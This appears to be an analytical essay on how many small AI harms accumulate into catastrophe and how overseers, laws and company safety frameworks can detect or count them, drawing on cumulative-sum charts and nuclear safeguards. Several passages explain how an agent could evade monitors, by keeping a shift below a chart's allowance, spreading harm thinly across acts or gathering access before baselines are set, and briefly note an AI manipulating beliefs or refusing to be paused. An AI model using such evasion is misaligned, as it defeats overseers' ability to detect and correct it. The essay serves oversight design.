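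*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies the first calculation to companies whose AI agents all rely on one software service. Most incidents hurt a single company, but some disrupt the service and hurt everyone. The chance of at least one such common loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X measures how much the agents misbehave, and ξ combines how often misbehaviour causes an incident with how often an incident spreads. If the agents cause 1,000 incidents on average and one in 1,000 spreads, the chance is again 63 percent. If the companies were divided among separate services so that only one incident in 10,000 spread widely, the chance would fall below 10 percent with the same number of incidents. The model treats several common losses as no worse than one, which suits a decisive act, and it doesn't count any slow damage from incidents that hurt only one company.

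### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much, so developers could stop worrying about the worst single act. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The setting therefore excludes AI systems that could quickly seize resources from people or corrupt their own training. Christiano wanted to separate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective for AI systems, from preventing sudden catastrophes. He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes.

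Three quantities define the setting:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, if the system behaves as intended from then on.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on the results of a given decision.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is to keep the system's total loss, compared with an aligned model, within O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant multiple of ρk√T.

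Ignoring constants, if ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the target is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If every decision went as badly as possible, the loss would be 1,000,000, so the target is a tenth of the worst possible total. This fraction falls as the number of decisions grows.

| Decisions (T) | Target (ρk√T) | Worst possible loss (ρT) | Target as a share of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
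| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1% |

The target guarantees nothing for the first 10,000 decisions. After that, the permitted loss per decision shrinks towards zero, so the target becomes steadily more useful.

Average behaviour is enough here because the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision. Suppose an aligned model makes every decision in a history, and we replace its choices with the real system's one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the loss, and together the replacements account for the whole difference between the two histories. Developers can therefore train the system on the decisions it actually faces. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but after about 100 decisions, and a loss of at most about 100 units, developers will have data from the new circumstances.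 They don't have to foresee every rare situation, because they can tolerate the loss and learn from it afterwards.

Mathematicians have proved that losses grow only with the square root of T for "convex" learning problems, in which a system that keeps improving can't get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them, partly because if training fails to find the best solution, that should hold back the aligned model in the comparison as much as the real one.

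The argument fails if a single act can be decisive. Suppose that everything at stake is worth 1,000,000 units and one decision could destroy it all. Then ρ is 1,000,000 and the target rises to 100 billion, far more than there is to lose, and retraining would come too late. Even when ρ is small, the product ρk has to be small too. Because k counts the decisions made before the next retraining, not the days, running ten times as many copies of a model makes k ten times as large.

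### When nobody can judge the pieces

The argument also assumes that somebody can judge how much harm each decision does. If the judges overlook a harm of b every time, the overlooked harm over T decisions is bT, and retraining never removes it because retraining relies on the same judgements. Suppose b is 0.01 in the example above, perhaps because each piece of advice leaves a customer slightly more dependent on the system. Over a million decisions, the overlooked harm is 10,000, compared with a target of 100,000. Over 100 million decisions, both are 1 million. Over ten billion, the overlooked harm is 100 million, compared with a target of 10 million.

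Random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones, because a judge who is too harsh as often as too lenient makes errors that mostly cancel. A judge who can't notice the effect of a single turn of the switch on Parfit's torture machine makes the same error at every turn, so the errors add up.

Christiano warned that harm can accumulate even when no single decision carries high stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, things could still get worse step by step if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing in each one. People also can't calculate the true value of a decision whose most important effects appear years later. Whether developers can prevent cumulative harm therefore depends on how well they judge each step.

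The stakes can also rise without any single decision raising them much. Dismissing one engineer who can restart the power grid by hand risks little while many others remain, but a great deal once a restart needs everyone who is left. If slow changes like these raised ρ from 1 to 100, the possible damage before retraining would rise from 100 to 10,000. Developers who measured the stakes only when they first deployed their system would be relying on an outdated figure.

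### One big jump or many moderate ones

Whether an extreme total is more likely to come from one large harm or from many moderate ones depends on how quickly larger harms become rarer. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines a class of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. Nobody is 100 feet tall, so the first total must mean that many students are fairly tall. The second probably means that one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle", although it doesn't require coordination, and the second the "catastrophe principle" or the principle of a single big jump.

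Follower counts have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the harm from accidents also has a heavy tail, and each of two independent accidents has a 1 in x² chance of doing more than x units of harm. The total could pass 200 because one accident does that much by itself, which has a chance of about 1 in 20,000, or because both do more than 100, which has a chance of 1 in 100 million.

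The comparison reverses when the tail is light. If the chance that an accident does more than x units of harm is e^(−x²), one of the two accidents will do more than 4 units about once in 4.4 million cases, while both will do more than 2 units about once in 3,000.

For n independent harms and a very large total t, the principle states:

P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ n × P(X₁ > t)

The right-hand side is roughly the chance that at least one harm exceeds t by itself. This holds for power laws, like the 1 in x² example. It also holds for some tails that fall faster, as *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes.

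The harms done by copies of one AI model are unlikely to be independent. If two harms are always equal, a large total means that both are large, so no single jump explains it. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence there can be before the principle fails, and includes a case in which one large value explains an extreme total only some of the time. A patient agent's acts are even less independent, because the agent chooses each one to fit the others.

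One big jump in the statistics can also result from many small steps. Wierman shows that multiplying random quantities almost always produces a heavy tail, even if each of them has a light one. Harms that worsen each other multiply in this way. Suppose that the damage from an error in a shared database either doubles or halves each week, with equal chances. The chance that it doubles every week for 20 weeks is about one in a million, and the damage would then be about a million times as large. A list of incidents would show this as one enormous event, even though it took 20 steps and people could have intervened after any of them. Heavy-tailed harm is therefore compatible with both routes to catastrophe.

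### What the data show about AI

The most relevant figures come from ordinary cyber insurance. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 150 incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each hit several organisations, using the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss. Incidents ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer. At that rate, each tenfold larger class of incident does nearly twice as much total damage as the class below it, so the largest incidents contribute the most despite being rare. The pattern must stop somewhere, because losses can't exceed what people own, but we can't tell where from the claims data. Two other curves, which predict fewer extreme incidents, fitted the data about as well.

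Henderson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a $200 billion incident would happen about once in 206 years, though their estimates of that interval vary enormously. That loss would be less than 0.2 percent of annual world output, far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

The largest of these incidents each had one cause and many victims. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at thousands of organisations on the same day. An insurer would see many moderate losses if it filed every claim separately, but a single jump if it grouped them by cause. The choice of grouping can therefore determine which principle the data seem to support.

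AI may have a similar structure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could reach many customers. Backup models from other suppliers reduce that danger. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, also think the worst AI incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the extremes. But the worst incident on record tends to be larger when there are more incidents. If AI incidents followed the same curve as the cyber claims, a tenfold increase in their number would make the largest about 22 times as large, even if each AI system were no more dangerous than before.

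In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions each and rated every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). For 17 of the models, the frequency of errors fell more slowly with severity than an exponential curve would predict. Two models with the same error rate could differ greatly in how severe their errors were. With each additional level of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

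A scale that ends at 4 can't show a heavy tail, since no error on it can be a thousand times as bad as another. The more useful result is that models' average behaviour on easy questions was a poor guide to their extreme errors on hard ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to estimate how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The estimate was too low for 17 models and came within a factor of 1.5 for only four.

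Records of real incidents are weaker still. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96 percent of the self-driving car incidents it examined had a severity rating of negligible or minor, and that only three were "substantial", which is too few to estimate the shape of the severity distribution's tail.

Researchers would have better evidence if they used an open-ended measure, such as deaths or money lost, and grouped harms by cause. They could then examine the worst years. If one incident accounted for most of the extra harm in those years, AI would fit the catastrophe principle, and if many incidents were each somewhat worse than usual, it would fit the conspiracy principle. Even good incident records would be biased towards single events, because they leave out harms that don't happen on a particular day, such as a junior accountant never being hired or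 a doctor slowly losing a skill.

### How many choices should caution cover?

Without good estimates of the odds, many people turn to a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against serious threats before there is scientific certainty about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A company can easily meet that burden if the proposal is small enough, by showing that one more AI deployment is almost harmless.

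Some philosophers interpret precaution as "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Defenders of the rule avoid such timid choices by applying it only under certain conditions, including that the probabilities are unknown and the worst outcomes are unacceptable.

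Whether those conditions hold depends on how many acts the decision-maker considers together. If one government office replaces three clerks with AI, the worst outcome may be a month of late payments, so maximin doesn't apply. If a thousand offices do the same, the worst outcome may be a state that can't function when the AI fails, so maximin could forbid the whole programme even though it wouldn't forbid any single replacement.

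Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that this problem affects precautionary principles in general. They require action once a possible harm is likely enough and severe enough, but most serious risks reach that point only by accumulating. For example, a government that refuses any project with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would approve a hundred projects that each have a 0.5 percent chance, even though together they would have a 39 percent chance. Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle is effective only if it governs a series of choices over time.

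Thoma adds that such a principle also invites delay. The threshold is usually vague, so one more step never clearly crosses it, and people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. A government that allowed itself a total risk of 1 percent would have used all of it after two of the projects. But if both passed safely, officials could dismiss those risks as past and start counting again from zero.

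That mistake is more serious when harm accumulates than when each act has an independent chance of being decisive. With independent chances, after 500,000 safe actions in the first calculation above, the remaining 500,000 carry a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, the same as if the earlier ones had never happened. Officials who restart the count are right about the odds ahead, though they are breaking the limit they set for the whole series. With cumulative harm, they are wrong about what lies ahead as well, because the first 500,000 actions have already done half the damage.

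Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. Each new deployment brings clear benefits and a tiny risk, so a decision-maker who considers it alone should approve it, while one who considers all deployments together should probably hold back. The principle doesn't determine which view to take. Vredenburgh adds that the risk of a single decisive act builds up in the same way, because each decision to develop a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total probability of extinction. The catastrophe might be a single act, but it would follow many choices that each looked reasonable. Given how governments have handled climate change, Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view.

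Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics but not as an objection to the principle. They argue that someone who applied it perfectly would ban AI development at some point, for two reasons. The first is "sophisticated choice", which means considering how today's decision affects later ones. Suppose a year of AI development carries a direct risk of only 0.1 percent, but makes the world 5 percentage points more likely to later build a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The indirect risk is then 1 percent, ten times the direct one.

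This is a good reply for anyone whose decision changes what happens later, such as a group of governments acting together. It is weaker for a single company in a race. If its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, the company adds almost nothing to the later risk, and every other company in the race could say the same. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is hard to apply without international coordination.

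Their other reason is that a rising risk must eventually pass the permitted level, even if nobody can tell exactly when. That is true if the yearly risk keeps growing. If it stayed at 0.5 percent, a yearly limit of 1 percent would never take effect, although the cumulative risk would reach 39 percent over a century. A limit on cumulative risk would take effect, but only if officials kept including the risk from years they had already survived, which Thoma expects them not to do.

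Cappelen and colleagues are therefore right that the principle need not approve an endless series of small risks, but Thoma and Vredenburgh are right that people could follow it in good faith and still approve one. Governments could make this less likely by deciding in advance which choices to count together, over what period, and how much total risk to allow. An exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but people could no longer use vagueness as an excuse. Applying it would still require estimating the risk that each choice adds, and for AI those estimates are mostly guesses.

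Governments would also have to act before the risk reached the limit. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and rose by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would reach a limit of 1 percent in the tenth year. If phasing out the dangerous systems took four years, governments would have to begin in the sixth year, when the risk was 0.6 percent and opponents could correctly say it was still within the limit.

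## How to detect a trend that no single act reveals

A government can keep total harm within a limit only if someone can tell how large the total has become. Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary distinguishes "abrupt diversion", in which a state takes enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms in the case of plutonium) in a single action, from "protracted diversion", in which it takes small amounts that add up to that much between two full stock-takings. Inspectors can find an abrupt diversion by making extra checks during the year. To find a protracted one, they compare the plant's accounts for the whole period with the material actually there.

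### Adding up small deviations

Suppose an overseer counts the new permissions that a company's AI agents request each day. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ. An ordinary control chart, which factories use to monitor production, raises an alarm when one day's count is more than 3σ from the normal average. It detects a large jump quickly but can miss a small, lasting rise for months, because it tests each day's count separately.

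The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the new reading is above the normal average, in standard deviations. The overseer subtracts an allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up in S. The overseer investigates when S passes a limit, h. Because S never falls below zero, an agent can't use a long quiet period to offset later misbehaviour.

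The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 readings with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh, the true average rises to about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total grows like this:

| Reading | Value | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.491 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 59.762 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 59.462 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 59.302 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
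| 11 | 55.679 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 57.155 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. The ordinary chart gives no alarm, because none of the 15 readings is above 65. The highest, 60.7, came before the change.

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because any alarm then is false, and short after a real change. The figures below for k = 0.5 and h = 5 come from the documentation for SAS, a statistics program, and agree with the textbook's. The last column combines the textbook's figures with one from JMP, another statistics program.

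| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Running total, watching for rises | Running total, watching for rises and falls | Each reading alone, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 931 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |

The running total detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the ordinary chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2 readings on average instead of 2.6.

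Bourazas (2026) says in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the overseer wants to catch. An agent that knew k could keep its shift below k. If the shift is 0.25 and the chart subtracts k = 0.5 from each reading, the running total falls by 0.25 per reading on average, ignoring its floor at zero, so only a chance run of high readings sets off the alarm. With k = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of h = 8, the average wait to detect this shift falls from 142 readings to 84, but false alarms come every 737 readings instead of every 931.

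No single setting of Page's chart is best for every kind of loss. *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012) therefore suggests running two charts at nuclear plants, one with a large k and small h for abrupt losses and one with a smaller k and larger h for protracted losses. An AI company could do the same with its agents' spending or access requests.

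### The limit of pooling

Even a well-tuned chart fails if the harm is spread thinly enough. Suppose an agent spreads a total harm H evenly over n acts, and the measurement of each act has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Each act then adds H/n. When the overseer adds up all n measurements, the harm adds up to H. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only to σ√n. The pooled signal, meaning the harm divided by the noise, is

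H / (σ√n)

Splitting the harm across n acts divides the signal in each act by n, and pooling the acts recovers only a factor of √n. The table uses H = 10, σ = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Acts (n) | Signal in each act | Pooled signal | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6% |

With 10,000 acts, the overseer does barely better than someone who raises the alarm at random 5 percent of the time. For the overseer to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the harm, the total would have to be 3.29σ√n, which is 329 instead of 10.

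Combining the measurements more cleverly would not remove this limit. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) considers a thief who spreads a fixed loss over several accounting periods in the way that is hardest to detect. The inspector's best test against this thief is to check only the overall balance. But that means waiting until the last period ends, when the material may already be in a bomb. Checking each period would give an earlier warning of a large theft but a lower chance of finding a well-spread one.

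Burr and colleagues simulated a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used nuclear fuel, and found that losses were much harder to detect when spread across tanks. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, their combined tests detected 85 percent of the losses they classed as large when the material came from one tank, but only 7 percent when it came from all the tanks.

However, a trend is easier to detect where there is little normal activity to hide it. Burr and colleagues found it much easier to detect plutonium leaving through a waste stream that should contain very little. Similarly, an overseer might learn much more from an agent's two attempts to open a backup archive that its work never requires than from its 10,000 ordinary purchases.

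### Counting what has built up

The purchases and thefts are a flow of single acts, and the money left in the safe is a stock, the total those acts add to or reduce. An auditor's error in counting the cash does not depend on how many times a thief opened the safe. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 and the thief took 10, the signal is 10 whether the thief made four visits or 10,000. If the auditor has to compare two counts, each with this error, the signal falls to about 7, which is still about 70 times the pooled signal for 10,000 acts.

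Counting what is in a safe reveals a loss only if the auditor knows how much should be there. At a reprocessing plant, that figure is calculated from measurements of everything that went in and out, so it includes any errors in those measurements. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 estimate for Japan's large Rokkasho plant, which was still in start-up testing when Lyman wrote. With a measurement error of 1 percent and one stock-taking a year, a loss would have to exceed 246 kilograms of plutonium before inspectors could be 95 percent sure of it. That is more than 30 times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

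Overseers can sometimes detect a decline by comparing what remains with a fixed requirement. For example, if a region needs 40 engineers to restart its power grid by hand, overseers can count those still employed without reconstructing every dismissal since the first AI system arrived.

A known discrepancy can still go unresolved. At a Japanese fuel plant that opened in 1988, the gap between recorded and measured plutonium had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator thought the missing material was dust stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments had an error of about 15 percent, so inspectors couldn't rule out that someone had taken 8 kilograms. According to Lyman, the operator agreed to stop and clean the plant only after a campaign group made the gap public. The work cost $100 million and reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms. An innocent explanation may well be right,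 as it mostly was here, but inspectors need a way to check it before the discrepancy grows.

Material accounts can also catch accidents that other instruments miss. In 2005, staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the first warning came from the department that kept the material accounts. By then, the leak had been growing for eight months. Stock counts are more sensitive to slow losses than checks on each act, but only if staff do them often enough.

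People who know a count is coming can also prepare for it. The IAEA lists borrowing nuclear material from another plant during an inspection as a way to hide a theft. Similarly, a ministry could bring back retired staff for the day to pass a test of whether it can work without AI, so some tests should be unannounced.

### Baselines that move

Many monitoring systems compare current values with the recent past, so they can miss a slow, steady rise. Suppose AI systems make 20 percent of an agency's decisions without human involvement, and the share rises by one percentage point a month. An alarm goes off if the share is more than 10 points above its average over the previous 12 months. Once the rise has lasted a year, the share stays 6.5 points above that average, so the alarm never goes off, even when the share reaches 80 percent after five years. An alarm with a baseline fixed at 20 percent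 would go off in the eleventh month.

However, a fixed baseline will keep setting off alarms after a change that everyone wanted. The agency could then explicitly decide to adopt a new baseline, while continuing to publish the comparison with the old one. People would at least have to notice and approve the change.

The starting period also matters. Burr and colleagues note that inspectors who learn what is normal from past data have to assume that nobody was stealing while those data were collected. If a company measured its agents' normal behaviour after one of them had begun to gather access, gathering access would count as normal on the chart.

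### Too many alarms

An overseer who doesn't know where a slow change will appear might watch everything, but limiting false alarms then makes a change in any one measure harder to detect. Suppose a company follows 200 independent measures, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every month. It should expect two false alarms a month and has an 87 percent chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to about 1 percent, it would have to raise each alarm threshold from 2.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. Its chance of detecting a three-standard-deviation rise in one measure that month would then fall from 75 to 19 percent.

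The problem is worse if each copy of a model has its own chart. If 100,000 copies each take 1,000 actions a day, and every action adds a reading to the running total described above, the company would receive about 107,000 false alarms a day. With one reading per copy per day, it would still receive about 107. It could investigate all 107 only if most investigations were quick. It also could not treat an alarm as proof, the way tax agents did when they seized honest shopkeepers' deposits.

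For this reason, Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every proposed test at once. Burr and colleagues instead use simulations to set the thresholds for all their tests together. For AI, this favours choosing a short list of measures in advance and keeping the rest of the data for investigations.

### What to count for AI

One possible measure is the share of important decisions that AI makes without people. An agency could draw 1,000 decisions at random each year and check whether a person could have changed the outcome. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the agency could detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent, whether it came from ten handovers to AI or 10,000. But the agency would count an official who approves everything as a person in control. It could test for this by adding deliberately wrong decisions to those the officials review and counting how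 many they reject.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a broader score of human influence, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The score depends on whether people can in practice challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. It doesn't measure how influence is divided, so a society in which everyone has some influence could score the same as one in which a few people have nearly all of it.

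Another candidate is the ability to work without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formalizes this for one person with an AI adviser. It subtracts what the person can now expect to achieve from what they could have achieved at the start with no adviser, judging both by the person's original goals. This baseline can't drift, though the paper leaves for later work the case where the adviser changes what the person wants. An institution could test this ability with a drill, such as running a hospital for a day without its AI systems and counting how many patients it can treat. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial measured something similar when it took AI away from 13 doctors.

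To measure how concentrated access is, a company could give a team of testers all the permissions that copies of one model hold and count how many essential systems the team could shut down. Counting the permissions themselves would be a poor measure. Like the auditor's count, the test's result would depend on what the model can reach today, however slowly it gained that access.

Any of these measures could become less reliable if AI systems were trained to improve it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of total human power as a goal for AI systems. The paper reports that this goal creates many desirable incentives, but that a system pursuing it might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. Overseers would therefore need at least one measure that no AI system is trained to improve.

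There are far more proposals for tracking such trends than regularly collected data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests following military systems over time to detect a loss of human control before its worst effects, but adds that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. They also need to find the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence. Until they do, a yearly measure could show that people were losing influence, but not how much more they could lose before the loss became irreversible.

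Sharma and colleagues come closest to providing an existing series, having tracked potentially disempowering conversations with Claude for about a year. Their figures measure a flow, the share of conversations of this kind, rather than the stock of people with lasting false beliefs. The share could stay constant while the stock grew, or rise while most people recovered within a week. To measure the stock, researchers would have to question the same people every year, including some who never use a chatbot.

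## Whether laws and company thresholds count cumulative harm

Companies are more likely to track a slow trend if a law, or their own safety policy, counts the harm from that trend. The first American state laws on the most capable AI models count only harm from a single incident. European rules can more easily count harm that builds up over time, while company policies focus on a few dangerous abilities.

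### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definition. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to one of two results:

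- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with concerns such as misinformation and privacy.

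An incident that injures 51 people therefore passes the law's threshold for deaths and injuries. But if 100,000 separate incidents each killed 50 people, none of them would pass it, even though the total of five million deaths would be a catastrophe by Chin's standard.

The law does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether small harms that accumulate over time count as one. Suppose an AI agent steals $20 from each of 60 million bank accounts over a year, or $1.2 billion in total. A prosecutor might call that one incident, while the developer might call it 60 million. An earlier draft covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The thefts would clearly have counted as a scheme. By September, lawmakers had lowered the number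 of people to 50 but deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's analysis that month listed narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

California's reporting duty covers some smaller harms. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures even one person. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines information from these incidents. But that report will include only incidents that were each serious enough to report, so it will leave out slight harms.

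New York moved towards the single-incident approach in 2026. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. An amendment changed the wording to specify harm from a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

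The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The act also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company has followed the law's requirements, which do not include adding up small harms.

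California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend updates. The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend any change to their laws, in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

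### Systemic risk in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), "systemic risk" means a risk with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The Act sets no number of deaths and does not require a single event, so many small harms could together meet this definition.

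The main obstacle to counting cumulative harm under the EU AI Act is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. If cheap older models were enough to make government offices gradually lose the ability to work without AI, that loss might not count. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify how governments and companies implement it.

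A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's safety rules, lists "compounding or cascading" among the features that can make a risk systemic. It explains this as a risk that triggers other systemic risks or chain reactions, which fits a series of grid failures better than a slow loss of skilled staff. Another listed feature, lasting change that is difficult or impossible to reverse, fits gradual disempowerment better.

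Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition would not cover a country that could switch off its AI systems but could not feed its people afterwards. The entry on manipulation comes closer to cumulative harm, because it covers influence on large populations, "particularly through multi-turn interactions", and people may not notice this influence.

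The code also requires companies to consider public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power when they look for further risks. They must judge whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. The overall judgment combines the different risks from one model, but not the effects of many companies' models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, so the duties would mostly not cover harm from hundreds of smaller models.

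The AI Act mentions gradual harm most clearly in a different part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm. The harm could still be hard to prove, since the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion could not rule out zero effect. The ban also would not apply to a thousand offices that replaced clerks with honest and helpful AI.

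### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic track

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm does not have to come from one incident. But OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", which excludes slow harms that people could still repair. A slow but permanent loss of human influence might meet that criterion, but it would probably fail another, that the company can measure the risk.

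In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. The first version, from December 2023, had included it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it. The resulting harm must be "at severe scale", but it can build up across many conversations.

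Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it did not think it understood them well enough. Anthropic has since given more attention to the patient accumulation of small acts, which its August 2026 risk report includes among the pathways to catastrophe.

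### Twenty thousand separate injuries

Suppose 50 million people ask an AI model for health advice. Without it, 200,000 of them a year would suffer a serious injury because they sought treatment too late. The model is slightly too reassuring, and the number rises to 220,000. The 20,000 additional injuries happen in different homes on different days, and nobody intended them.

The 20,000 extra injuries are 400 times the threshold in the American state laws, but those laws would not cover them, because there is no single incident and the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. Restoring California's phrase "course of conduct" would therefore make no difference. Restoring New York's original wording would not help either, since, as Cooley notes, it relied on the same general categories of conduct.

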